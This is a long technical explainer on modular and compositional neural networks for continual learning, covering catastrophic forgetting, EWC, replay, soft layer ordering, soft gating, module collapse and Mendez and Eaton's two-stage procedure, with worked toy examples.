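# Modular and compositional networks for continual learning: does reusing learned modules prevent forgetting, and what does it cost in flexibility?

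## Forgetting, flexibility and what modules are meant to change

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies networks that learn tasks one after another, usually without keeping all the data from earlier tasks. Its oldest problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network's performance on earlier tasks can collapse when it trains on a new one. McCloskey and Cohen described the effect in 1989. They taught a small network the addition facts that involve a one, then those that involve a two, and a single round of training on the twos spoiled its answers to the ones.

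Some researchers have tried to prevent forgetting by replacing the network's fixed stack of layers with a set of modules that each task combines in its own way. A module is a self-contained trainable piece, such as a single layer. A task's structure specifies which modules it uses, where, and with what weight. If a new task can mostly reuse existing modules, the network has to change little and should forget little. But changing so little may also make the network less flexible, limiting what it can learn from the new task.

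### One weight, two tasks

Networks learn by gradient descent. Each training step measures the error on the current task (the loss), computes whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and changes every weight slightly in that direction.

A model with a single weight, w, is trained on task A and then on task B. Task A has the loss (w − 1)², so training on A ends at w = 1 with no error. Task B has the loss (w − 3)². At w = 1 the gradient of B's loss is 2(1 − 3) = −4, so a step size of 0.25 moves the weight up by 1, to w = 2. The next two steps move it to 2.5 and 2.75, and it continues towards 3. Over these three steps, B's error falls from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0.06, while A's error rises from 0 to 1, 2.25 and 3.06, and approaches 4 as training continues. Training on B works as designed, but it doesn't use A's loss, so nothing keeps the weight near 1.

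Fixing w at 1 protects A completely but leaves B with a permanent error of 4. Real networks show a milder version of this. In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem (2016) compared ways of adding a task to a trained image classifier. Freezing the old layers and training only a new output layer typically gave weaker results on the new task, because the old layers don't represent some of the information it needs.

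Between the extremes, w = 2 leaves an error of 1 on each task, and no other value gives a smaller total. This is the stability-plasticity trade-off, where stability means keeping what the network has learned and plasticity means being able to learn more.

The conflict is total when there is only one weight, but this is rarely the case in practice. A large network has many weight settings that solve A equally well, and some of them may also solve B. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue that the trade-off depends on spare capacity and on whether anything in the training objective refers to the old data. They trained a small language model close to saturation, after which it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model that had been trained far less improved its Spanish without getting worse at English when it was penalized for changing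 its old outputs.

### Fine-tuning, elastic weight consolidation and replay

Experiments on shared weights repeatedly use the same three training methods. The baseline is plain fine-tuning, which trains on the current task's data and does nothing to protect earlier learning, as happened with w above. Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when it trains few weights. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained small add-on sets of weights, each less than 0.5% of the size of the language model it modified, and the model's general abilities could still degrade catastrophically.

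Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) comes from Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. After task A it records the value θ*ᵢ of every weight and an estimate Fᵢ of how much that weight matters to A. Training on B then minimises

L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The second term pulls each weight back toward its old value. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, sets the strength of the pull on each weight. Near a minimum, it measures how sharply A's loss rises when the weight moves. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one.

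Adding a second weight, v, to the toy model shows why unequal springs help. Suppose A's loss does not depend on v, and B's loss is (w + v − 3)². After training on A, w = 1 and v = 0. With equal springs, such as a penalty of 2(w − 1)² + 2v², training on B settles at w = 1.5 and v = 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on A and 1 on B. EWC puts no spring on v because changing v does not affect A's loss, so v moves to 2, w stays at 1, and both errors are zero.

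Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern on handwritten digits whose pixels they shuffled differently for each task. Holding all weights equally close to their old values limited the damage to the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. EWC limited the damage and still let the network learn the second task. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, again found less forgetting with EWC than with plain training, but the network sometimes learned later tasks slightly less well. The replication did not fully match the original accuracies.

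EWC's constraints on changing the weights add up as the network learns more tasks. Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato (2020), in *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors*, argue that methods like EWC must eventually forget or stop learning because the network's capacity is fixed. Measurements by Li, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of forgetting and plasticity in continual learning*, point to a less visible drawback as well. In networks trained on up to 30 tasks in sequence, EWC suppressed forgetting, but the internal representations of examples from the same class became more and more spread out, eventually more than in a network trained on all the tasks at once.

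Experience replay keeps a buffer of old examples and mixes them into training on the new task. In the one-weight model, this puts A's loss back into the gradient, which pulls w towards the compromise at 2. The buffer can be small. In *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (2019), replay beat the competing methods even with very small buffers, some holding about one example per class. In *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018), agents learned from 900 million frames of experience, and cutting the buffer from 450 million frames to 5 million made forgetting only slightly worse.

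Language models can replay examples they generate themselves instead of stored ones. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 2 million parameters on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition in turn. Training without replay erased each earlier skill. Replaying the model's own generated examples eliminated this forgetting.

### Between one network and many

All three methods assume that every task uses the same weights. Such a monolithic network passes each task through the same layers in the same order, though each task often has its own output layer. Later tasks can therefore use what the network learned from earlier ones, but they are also affected by any damage that earlier training did.

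Independent models are at the other extreme, with a separate network for each task. Training on B changes none of the parameters used for A, so forgetting is impossible. However, B must be learned from scratch, even when A's network has already learned most of what B requires, and each new task adds a full network to storage.

Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, place modular networks between a single monolithic network and independent networks for each task. Like a monolithic network, a modular one should allow transfer between tasks through shared modules, and its total size should grow more slowly than the number of tasks. It should also protect older tasks from forgetting, as independent networks do, because each task can have its own private structure and training can leave the modules that older tasks depend on unchanged.

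Giving each task a private multiplier s makes the one-weight model modular. The model then computes s·w, where w is the module and s is the structure. Training on task A gives w = 1 and s = 1. Training on task B keeps w fixed and sets B's own s to 3, which brings B's error to zero without changing A's. Sharing w saves no parameters in this example, because s does all the fitting and each task needs its own. The saving appears when a module holds thousands of weights and the structure only a handful.

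In the same model, reuse would fail if task A had left w at 0, because no multiplier could then help B. Either w would have to change, which would again risk forgetting A, or B would need a new module of its own (expansion). Much of the design of a modular system is deciding when to change an existing module and when to add a new one.

Systems also differ in the form their structure takes. Some use soft layer ordering, which keeps one fixed set of mixing weights for each task, and others use soft gating, in which a small network computes the mixing weights for each input. To pick the right structure, many systems need a task label at test time, which identifies the task an input belongs to.

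### Measuring what a network keeps and what it can still learn

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the network on every task each time it finishes one, and enter the results in a grid. Write R(i, j) for the accuracy on task j after learning task i, T for the number of tasks, and S(j) for the accuracy the same kind of network reaches when it learns task j alone. An invented example with three tasks, in per cent:

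| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After learning task 1 | 90 | | |
| After learning task 2 | 79 | 84 | |
| After learning task 3 | 72 | 81 | 87 |
| Learned alone, S(j) | 90 | 80 | 89 |

- Forward accuracy is the average accuracy on each task immediately after learning it: (1/T) Σ R(i, i) = (90 + 84 + 87)/3 = 87.
- Final accuracy is the average over all tasks at the end of the sequence: (1/T) Σ R(T, i) = (72 + 81 + 87)/3 = 80.
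- Forgetting is the average drop between those two moments, leaving out the last task, which has had no time to fade: (1/(T − 1)) Σ [R(i, i) − R(T, i)] = (18 + 3)/2 = 10.5.
- Transfer on task i is R(i, i) − S(i). Task 2 gained 84 − 80 = 4 points from what came before it. Task 3 lost 2, so earlier learning got in its way or left too little room.

Published definitions of forgetting vary. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract in the opposite order from the formula above and call the result backward transfer, so forgetting is negative. Veniat and colleagues keep the negative sign but call the result forgetting. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure the drop from the network's best accuracy on a task to its final accuracy. If accuracy on a task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, their measure gives 0.3, while the formula above gives 0.2. Forward accuracy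 also has other names, such as "average learning accuracy" in *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024).

Low forgetting alone proves little, since a network that learns nothing has nothing to forget. In *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026), a study of gynecological image segmentation, stronger EWC penalties substantially reduced measured forgetting, but the network learned the current task less well.

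Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results quantify this trade-off. Their networks learned 20 tasks, each made of digits rotated by a different angle, with five passes over each task's data. They report final accuracy and backward transfer, from which forward accuracy can be calculated.

| Learner | Forward accuracy | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, plain fine-tuning | about 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
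| One network, EWC | about 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Independent models | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| One network, data of all tasks shuffled together | | 0.89 | |

EWC's forward accuracy was about ten points lower, but its final accuracy was 18 points higher. The independent models forgot nothing but learned each task worst. This was partly because each had only a twentieth of the single network's hidden units, so the result overstates how much isolation harms learning.

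### Two meanings of "joint training"

The last row of that table shows what many papers call joint training, in which one network trains on the data of all tasks at once. Li and Hoiem use the term this way and treat the result as an upper bound for their own method. In *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, Mendez and Eaton (2020) instead use it for a learner that meets the tasks one at a time and updates its modules and structure together on the current task. They compare this learner with one that first finds a structure while the modules stay frozen, and only then adjusts the modules. It is clearer to call learning from all the data at once multi-task training, and to keep joint training for updating modules and structure together.

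Joint training uses the same data as the method being tested but updates the network in a different order, while multi-task training gives the network access to different data. Beating joint training therefore doesn't show how close a method comes to multi-task training. A two-stage learner that finishes at 80%, for example, could beat joint training at 70% and still fall short of multi-task training at 90%.

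A good result in sequential learning does not show whether modules and structure should change together, either. *CGL* (2026) describes a system that learns to operate graphical interfaces one task after another. In one task order, it slightly outperformed a multi-task run with reinforcement learning, which scored 82.41%. Multi-task training is therefore a reference point rather than a strict upper limit, although a supervised multi-task run had the highest score, 83.48%.

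Preventing forgetting may not be enough to match joint training, in which a network trains at each stage on all the data so far. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, saved a copy of the network after every stage of training and pooled the features of all the copies, so that nothing learned could be lost. The pooled copies performed better than plain sequential training but worse than joint training.

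One of their experiments suggests why. The first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. The test was to tell odd digits from even ones in noisy images. Training on both tasks together produced features that carried over to the test better than those of the pooled copies. The gap also appeared when Hess and colleagues split one image collection at random into four parts, so it does not depend on the tasks being different.

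Frozen modules are much like those saved copies. They lose nothing, but if each was trained on a single task, none has been trained to work for two tasks at once. Replay can partly make up for this by putting old and new examples in the same training batch. This took far more stored data than preventing forgetting usually does. With about 3% of the old examples, replay struggled to match the pooled copies, and with about 30% it closed half of the remaining gap.

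## Soft layer ordering and soft gating

Networks that share layers between tasks usually apply those layers in the same order for every task. *Beyond Shared Hierarchies* (Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2017) calls this parallel ordering and reports it in every type of multi-task network it reviews. Parallel ordering fits the common view that a network's early layers pick out simple features and its later layers build more complex ones from them.

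Parallel ordering limits sharing because a layer that one task uses at depth 1 can help other tasks only at depth 1. If another task needs the same operation at depth 3, the network has to learn it again in a different layer. Each layer also has to produce features that suit every task at its depth, which becomes harder as the number of tasks grows.

### Using the same layers in a different order

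Meyerson and Miikkulainen tested whether tasks need to apply shared layers in the same order. They gave a network with two shared layers, W₁ and W₂, two tasks made of random inputs with random yes-or-no labels, so the tasks had almost nothing in common. In the parallel version, both tasks applied W₁ and then W₂. In the permuted version, one task applied W₂ first. With linear layers, the permuted network fitted two tasks of n examples each as well as the parallel network fitted two tasks of n/2 examples each. The permuted version had a similar advantage in small nonlinear networks.

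This works because W₂W₁ and W₁W₂ are usually different matrices, so the same weights give the two tasks different functions. These functions are not completely independent, because both products have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). If one task needs a matrix with trace 6 and the other needs one with trace 3, no pair of layers fits both exactly. Halving the output for the second task removes this mismatch, but requires storing one extra number for that task.

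### The formula for soft layer ordering

Permuted ordering still fixes each task's order before training. Soft layer ordering learns the order along with the layers. At every depth, the network runs all the modules on the same input and adds up their outputs, using weights that belong to the task. With k modules m₁, …, m_k and k depths, task t computes

h₀ = E_t(x)

h_d = Σⱼ s(t, j, d) · mⱼ(h_{d−1}), for d = 1, …, k

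ŷ = D_t(h_k)

where s(t, j, d) is the weight that task t puts on module j at depth d. The input map E_t converts the task's data to the size that the modules accept, and the output map D_t turns the last result into a prediction. All modules need inputs and outputs of the same shape, since any of them can follow any other.

The network stores a trainable score aⱼ for each module and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, sⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(aᵢ), so the weights at each depth sum to one. If one module has nearly all the weight at each depth, the result is close to an ordinary fixed order.

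A task's structure therefore consists of k² numbers, regardless of module size. In one of Meyerson and Miikkulainen's experiments, four 64-unit modules had 16,640 parameters in total. Each new task added 16 mixing weights, an output map with 65 parameters, and an untrained random input map.

Suppose module m₁ doubles a number and module m₂ adds one to it. Tasks A and B both receive the input 3, and their input and output maps leave numbers unchanged. Task A mostly doubles first, and task B mostly adds one first.

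| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on m₁ and m₂ at depth 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Result of depth 1 | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 |
| Weights on m₁ and m₂ at depth 2 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Result of depth 2 | 0.1 × 11.6 + 0.9 × 6.8 = 7.28 | 0.9 × 8.4 + 0.1 × 5.2 = 8.08 |

With weights of exactly 0 and 1, task A (double, then add one) would give 7 and task B (add one, then double) would give 8. Soft ordering comes close to both results with the same two modules. Training starts with all weights equal, which here would give 8 for both tasks, and the results diverge as each task's weights change.

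### Results with all tasks available at once

Meyerson and Miikkulainen compared soft ordering with parallel ordering and, in most experiments, also with permuted ordering and single-task networks. All versions had an equivalent set of core layers.

The clearest results come from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with each alphabet treated as a task. With 20% of the data held out for testing, networks each trained on a single alphabet had 38.10% error. Parallel ordering reduced this to 28.24%, and soft ordering to 24.11%. The best earlier multi-task method in the comparison had 29.53% error.

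On Omniglot, randomly permuted layer orders had an error of 33.18%, worse than parallel ordering. Image recognition seems to benefit from a progression from simple to complex features, which a random order disrupts. Soft ordering partly recovered this progression. One layer had most of its weight at early depths, although the network still used it substantially at later ones.

On CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 face photographs labelled with 40 attributes, soft ordering had an error of 8.79%, compared with 10.21% for parallel ordering. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of soft ordering, because an earlier parallel network with the same base image model had an error of 9.58%.

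Soft ordering can also help when the tasks are dissimilar. Meyerson and Miikkulainen trained one network on ten small data sets on subjects as different as wine, credit and breast cancer. Parallel and permuted ordering stopped improving after the first 1,000 training steps, while soft ordering continued to a clearly lower error. In all these comparisons, however, soft ordering used more computation because it ran every core layer at every depth.

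In networks that drew images of the digit 4, increasing the weight on one module widened the left side of the digit for every task and depth tested, though the effect was smaller at later depths. This suggests that the module performed much the same operation wherever the network used it.

These experiments did not test forgetting. They used multi-task training, in which every step combined a batch from each task, so there were no earlier tasks to forget. Soft ordering would not prevent forgetting by itself. Suppose that, in the example above, task A's correct answer is 8, and training on A alone changes m₁ from doubling to multiplying by 2.2. Task A's result rises from 7.28 to 8.00, but task B's also rises, from 8.08 to 8.96, although B's own weights have not changed. Meyerson and Miikkulainen suggested that a model could learn a new task by training only that task's mixing weights while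 the modules stay fixed. Mendez and Eaton later built on this idea for sequences of tasks.

### Weights that depend on the input

Soft gating replaces the fixed weight s(t, j, d) with one that a small network, the gate, computes from the previous depth's result:

h_d = Σⱼ gⱼ(h_{d−1}) · mⱼ(h_{d−1}), with Σⱼ gⱼ(h_{d−1}) = 1

Each task has its own gate at each depth. In the two-module example, a gate could give m₁ the score h − 3 and m₂ the score 0. The gate would then give doubling a weight of 0.5 for an input of 3 and 0.88 for an input of 5.

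For networks of fully connected layers, Mendez and Eaton used a single linear layer as the gate at each depth. With four modules of 64 units, these gates have about 1,040 parameters per task, compared with 16 for soft ordering. For each task, their convolutional networks needed a much larger gate, a second network with the same architecture as the main one.

Mendez and Eaton adapted soft gating from two systems that select modules instead of mixing them. In *Routing Networks* (2017), Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer describe a router that picks one module at each depth, applies it and passes the result back to the router to pick the next. Gradient descent can't train this choice directly, so they used reinforcement learning, giving the router a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. They trained the selected modules at the same time by ordinary gradient descent.

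The system reached 60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, divided into 20 tasks. Cross-stitch networks, which keep a network for each task and learn how to mix the networks' layers, reached 53%. But this best version of the system had a separate router for each task, which used only the task label and the depth, so it was closer to a hard version of soft layer ordering than to soft gating. A single router that also used the image reached 44%, and a soft mixture of the modules reached only 35%. Mixing modules therefore does not always improve accuracy, at least with the 20 modules per layer used in this test.

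Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, made the choice of modules depend fully on the input. At each layer, a controller selects K of the M available modules, and the layer adds or concatenates their outputs. On a small language-modelling test, choosing one of 15 modules gave a perplexity of 229.7 (lower is better). Always using the same single module gave 247.4, and always using the same three gave 241.3 with three times the computation in the modules.

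### Module collapse

Routers often end up sending almost everything through a few modules, a failure called module collapse. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that their single router often used only one or two modules at each depth for all the tasks.

The cause is a feedback loop. In *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019), Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues illustrate it with data points scattered around two different lines. Each module is a line that starts with a random slope, and the router selects the module closest to the data for all the points. That module gets all the training and improves, so the router selects it even more. It ends up as a compromise between the two lines. Another module could have fitted one of the lines far better, but it never gets enough training to do so.

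Soft weights weaken the loop because every module gets some training, but they do not remove it. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, analyse what happens when a module's weight becomes small. The module's gradient is multiplied by its weight, so a module with weight 0.01 learns at a hundredth of the full rate. The weight also becomes hard to change. With two modules, a small change in a score affects the output in proportion to s(1 − s), where s is one module's weight. This factor is 0.25 when the weights are equal and about 0.01 when one of them is 0.01.

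In their two-module model, a weight that starts ten times smaller takes roughly ten times as long to recover, even when the training signal consistently favours it. But collapse need not be permanent. In a simplified model where the modules keep learning and are all trained toward the same target, the weights eventually settle above zero.

Kirsch and colleagues avoided collapse by changing the training procedure. For each example in a small batch, their method tries ten combinations of modules sampled from the controller and keeps the best one found so far. It then trains the modules and the controller for 15 steps before revising the assignments, which gives modules time to improve on their assigned examples. On the language test with one module out of 15, their method gave a perplexity of 229.7, compared with 240.8 for standard reinforcement learning.

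Large mixture-of-experts models, in which a router selects among modules called experts, more often use a balancing loss. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives its usual form for n experts as

L_balance = n Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ

where fᵢ is the fraction of inputs sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert takes everything with certainty, it is 4. Training adds this loss to the main one, so a large balancing term can make the model worse at its actual task. An alternative adds a bias to each expert's score, raising it when the expert is underused and lowering it when it is overused.

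According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), routers in current models still usually collapse to sending inputs to only a small subset of the experts without such measures. The balancing loss also has side effects. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026), it made the router's weight vectors for different experts nearly three times more similar than the bias method did.

*Independent Modular Networks* (2023) points out that several modules can encode the same concept while all remain in use, so balanced use does not prove that the modules have learned different things. The usual checks for collapse would miss this duplication.

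### Why gates need more data

A gate can also make its choices too specific. Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues give the example of noisy points around a single line and three modules that multiply their input by 3, 0.1 and 0.8. Chains of up to three modules produce 19 different slopes. A router that selects modules separately for each input can use a different slope for each small group of points, and so fit the noise instead of the line. A structure fixed for the whole task can't do this, because one set of weights has to work for all the examples.

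Kirsch and colleagues' modular network had higher training accuracy than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, but its test accuracy was no better. The controller had overfitted to specific features, and a more constrained controller reduced this overfitting considerably.

Every method Mendez and Eaton tried with soft gating failed to generalise to new photographs of birds, although soft layer ordering could learn the same tasks. Each task had ten species and about 120 training images. They attribute the failure to the lack of data, but that is probably not the whole explanation, because soft gating worked on Omniglot, where each alphabet had between 224 and 880 training images spread over 14 to 55 characters.

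Task labels make routing easier because the router has far fewer situations to distinguish. In image experiments by Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, routers without labels scored about 30% below those with them, even when each layer had its own router. A single router for all layers, free to decide how many modules to apply, did no better than chance.

### The cost of running every module

Soft ordering and soft gating both run all k modules at each of k depths, so each input requires k² layer evaluations, compared with k in a monolithic network of the same depth. With four modules, that is 16 evaluations instead of 4. The modules have the same number of parameters as the monolithic network's layers, so soft ordering needs less storage than independent models, but it doesn't save computation. Soft gating also has to run the gates.

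Adding modules increases the computation further. A network with four depths that has grown to 20 modules needs 80 layer evaluations for a task that mixes all of them at each depth.

Selecting one module per depth brings this back to four, plus the router's own computation. Rosenbaum and colleagues found that adding modules had no apparent effect on the computation needed to train their routing network, whereas the computation for cross-stitch networks grew in proportion to the number of modules. On CIFAR-100, the routing network trained in 5.6 hours, compared with about 38 for the cross-stitch network.

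However, running fewer operations does not always take less time. In *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision*, Rokah, Veress and colleagues (2026) put eight small experts at the end of an image classifier and compared running all eight with selecting two for each image. Accuracy was almost the same, at 88.24% with all eight and 88.16% with two, but selecting two was slower on a GPU, taking 13.86 milliseconds per batch instead of 9.29. The GPU could run all eight experts together in one computation, while choosing experts and collecting their outputs added more work than it saved. The implementation was simple and the experts were very small, so the result applies to networks about as small as those in the early soft-ordering experiments, not to large language models.

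## Learning the structure first and the modules second

Mendez and Eaton extended the idea of training only a new task's mixing weights into a full procedure for learning tasks in sequence. They took the names of its two stages from Jean Piaget's theory of intellectual development. The first stage, assimilation, trains a structure that combines the existing modules for the new task. The second, accommodation, updates those modules and adds a new one if they do not suffice.

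In most of their experiments, each task gets 100 epochs (passes over its training data), and the existing modules change only in the last one. With replay and expansion, the procedure is:

```
train the modules on tasks 1 to 4 together,
    with a random, fixed structure for each task

for each later task:
    create a candidate module with random weights
    freeze the existing modules
    for 99 epochs, on each batch of the task's data:
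        candidate on:   update the structure and the candidate
        candidate off:  update the structure
    freeze the structure and unfreeze the modules
    for 1 epoch, on each batch of new and stored data:
        candidate on:   update all modules
        candidate off:  update the existing modules
    if validation accuracy is at least 5% better with the candidate:
        keep it
    otherwise:
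        delete it
    store 32 of the task's examples
```

The version without expansion omits the candidate. Both versions need task labels and have to know when a new task begins.

### The first four tasks

The procedure needs modules to combine, so it starts with multi-task training on the first four tasks. Each task gets a random structure that selects exactly one module at each depth, and every module appears in at least one structure. The structures stay fixed while the modules learn.

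Suppose task 1 draws modules 3, 1, 1 and 4, in that order, and task 2 draws 2, 3, 4 and 2. Module 3 then comes first in task 1 but takes module 2's output in task 2, and module 1 has to work on its own output. Training has to find weights for each module that work in all its positions. If the structures could change along with the weights, each module might settle at a single depth, and later tasks could not use it elsewhere.

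This may reduce performance on the first four tasks, which keep their random structures for the rest of the sequence. In Meyerson and Miikkulainen's Omniglot test, random layer orders led to higher error than a single order shared by all tasks.

The choice of the first four tasks also matters, because later tasks can recombine only what the modules learned from those four, plus whatever one epoch per task has added since. If all four need similar features, the fifth will have little variety to draw on. Mendez and Eaton ran each experiment ten times with different task orders and averaged the results, which evens out good and bad starts but does not show how much results vary between them. They gave every method they compared the same four-task start.

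### Ninety-nine epochs with frozen modules

From the fifth task on, assimilation trains only the new task's structure. Structure here includes the mixing weights and, as Méndez Méndez (2022) explains in *Lifelong Machine Learning of Functionally Compositional Structures*, a dissertation by the same first author, each task's input and output maps.

How much assimilation can learn therefore varies greatly between experiments. In the handwritten-digit tasks, the input map was random and fixed, so assimilation trained only the mixing weights and the output map, 81 parameters in total.

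In the bird tasks, a pretrained image network turned each photograph into 512 features, and a separate map was trained for each task to convert these to the 256 units that the modules accept. That map has about 131,000 parameters, half as many as the four modules together. Success on the bird tasks is therefore weaker evidence that recombining modules is enough, because training the input map could account for much of it.

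### One epoch of updating the modules

Accommodation freezes the new structure and trains the modules for one epoch. Mendez and Eaton tried it with plain fine-tuning, replay and EWC. Plain fine-tuning uses only the new task's data, so only the short training time protects the older tasks.

Replay adds 32 stored examples from each earlier task, and each example passes through its own task's structure. Thirty-two examples are about 0.3% of the training data for a digit task, but more than a quarter for a bird task.

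The EWC version uses a single batch of 32 examples to estimate how much the weights matter to a task. It also partly accounts for how weights in the same layer interact, which the simpler form of EWC ignores.

Earlier tasks' structures stay fixed during accommodation, so they cannot compensate for changes to the modules.

### Component dropout and the 5% rule

The procedure must compare the network with and without a new module to decide whether to keep it. Training two separate networks would take a lot of computation, so Mendez and Eaton use component dropout, which trains both versions within one network. Component dropout strictly alternates between training steps with and without the new module, whereas ordinary dropout switches off random units. The steps without the new module train the existing ones to work on their own in case the procedure removes it.

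No earlier task uses the candidate module, so it trains throughout assimilation without causing forgetting. Expansion therefore gives the new task a whole trainable layer during the 99 epochs when the other modules are frozen.

If a₁ is the validation accuracy with the candidate and a₂ the accuracy without it, the procedure keeps the candidate when

(a₁ − a₂) / a₂ ≥ 0.05

Because the threshold is relative, it is stricter for easy tasks than for hard ones. If accuracy without the candidate is 90%, the candidate has to raise it to 94.5%, which removes 45% of the errors. If accuracy without the candidate is 40%, the candidate only has to raise it to 42%, which removes about 3% of the errors. Above 95.2%, no candidate can pass, because it would need an accuracy of more than 100%.

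Small validation sets make the decision noisy. A bird task has about 30 validation images. If the network classifies 20 of them correctly without the candidate, one more correct image is a 5% relative improvement, so one image can determine whether the network grows.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose the seventh task is to sort photographs into five classes, with 2,000 training images and 500 validation images. The network has four modules and four depths, and it uses replay. The invented accuracies below are for validation images, in per cent:

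| | Task 7 with candidate | Task 7 without candidate | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| After 99 epochs of assimilation | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| After one epoch of accommodation | 75 | 69 | 74 |

During assimilation, each epoch has 63 batches of up to 32 images, and each batch gives one training step with the candidate and one without. Task 2 stays at exactly 75% because none of the modules it uses can change.

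Accommodation then trains the modules on the 2,000 new images and 192 stored ones, 32 from each of the six earlier tasks. Task 7 gains three points with or without the candidate module, and task 2 loses one point.

The candidate's relative improvement is (75 − 69)/69 = 8.7%, so the procedure keeps it as a fifth module. Task 7's structure now has 20 mixing weights, one for each of five modules at four depths. The procedure stores 32 of the task's images, and task 8 starts with five modules and a new candidate. If accuracy without the candidate had been 72%, the improvement would have been 4.2%, and the procedure would have deleted the candidate and left task 7's accuracy at 72%.

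### Why early updates can damage shared modules

The case for waiting to update the modules is that the first gradients on a new task are a poor guide to how the modules should change. In an earlier workshop paper, *A General Framework for Continual Learning of Compositional Structures*, Mendez and Eaton (2020) argue that changing modules before learning enough about the current task could damage them.

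The model s·w from the first section, where w is the shared module and s is a task's structure, shows how this can happen. Task A uses w = 1 with its own s = 1. Task B's target is s·w = 3, and its s starts at a random value of −0.5. Joint training updates both numbers. Because s is negative, the first gradient step, with a step size of 0.1, lowers w from 1 to 0.65. That step also makes s positive, so the following steps raise w. Training ends with w near 1.75, where B has no error and A has an error of about 0.57.

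Two-stage training first finds s = 3 while w stays at 1. The gradient of B's loss with respect to w is then zero, so accommodation doesn't change w or harm A. Joint training harmed A even though B could have used the module unchanged.

Research on fine-tuning pretrained networks supports a similar order. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) shows that misleading gradients from a randomly initialised output layer can distort good features. Training the output layer first and then the whole network reduces this distortion. The proof that this works covers a simple case with perfect pretrained features, where training the output layer alone would be enough.

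If early updates are especially harmful, accuracy on old tasks should fall most sharply just after a new task begins. Researchers have observed this sudden drop, followed by partial or complete recovery, and call the pattern the stability gap. It occurs even when the network keeps training on data from all earlier tasks. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found it in agents that learned from rewards and had complete access to their past tasks.

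The size of the drop depends strongly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In one test in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025), networks learned a sequence of digit tasks with a buffer of 1,000 examples. Plain gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, both reached about 98% average accuracy. But the lowest accuracies along the way averaged 94.3% with plain gradient descent and 48.5% with Adam.

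Early damage can therefore be severe but temporary. In the same experiments, however, lasting forgetting was greater than the temporary drop when buffers were small and images were harder. In those cases, protecting the modules during the first steps addresses only part of the problem.

A network can lose accuracy on a task and still retain knowledge of it. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) gave networks up to ten examples of a task before testing them on it. Networks trained by plain gradient descent recovered much of their lost accuracy and came close to some that had used replay. Retraining an old task's structure on a few examples might repair some forgetting in modular networks just as easily, but Mendez and Eaton's procedure leaves old structures fixed.

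The main comparison also changes two things at once. A two-stage learner updates its existing modules after finding a structure, and it does so for one epoch instead of 100. Less forgetting could come from the better timing, the smaller amount of change, or both.

Mendez and Eaton also varied how often accommodation interrupted assimilation, using replay on images of digits, clothing and birds. Less frequent accommodation generally gave higher average accuracy, and on the birds, very frequent accommodation did worse than the single-stage baselines. More frequent accommodation also meant more epochs of module updates, so this test does not separate the effect of when modules are updated from the effect of how much. Updating the modules for one epoch at the start of each task and then freezing them would test the argument about early gradients more directly.

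### What the separation assumes about the new task

Two-stage training assumes that the existing modules, with minor changes, can solve most of the new task. Méndez Méndez formally states a stronger assumption, that every task is a combination of subfunctions from one common set. In his example, a learner first counts the cats in an image, then locates the largest cat, then the largest dog. If it has learned separate modules for detecting cats, detecting dogs, locating and counting, it can count dogs by combining the dog-detection and counting modules.

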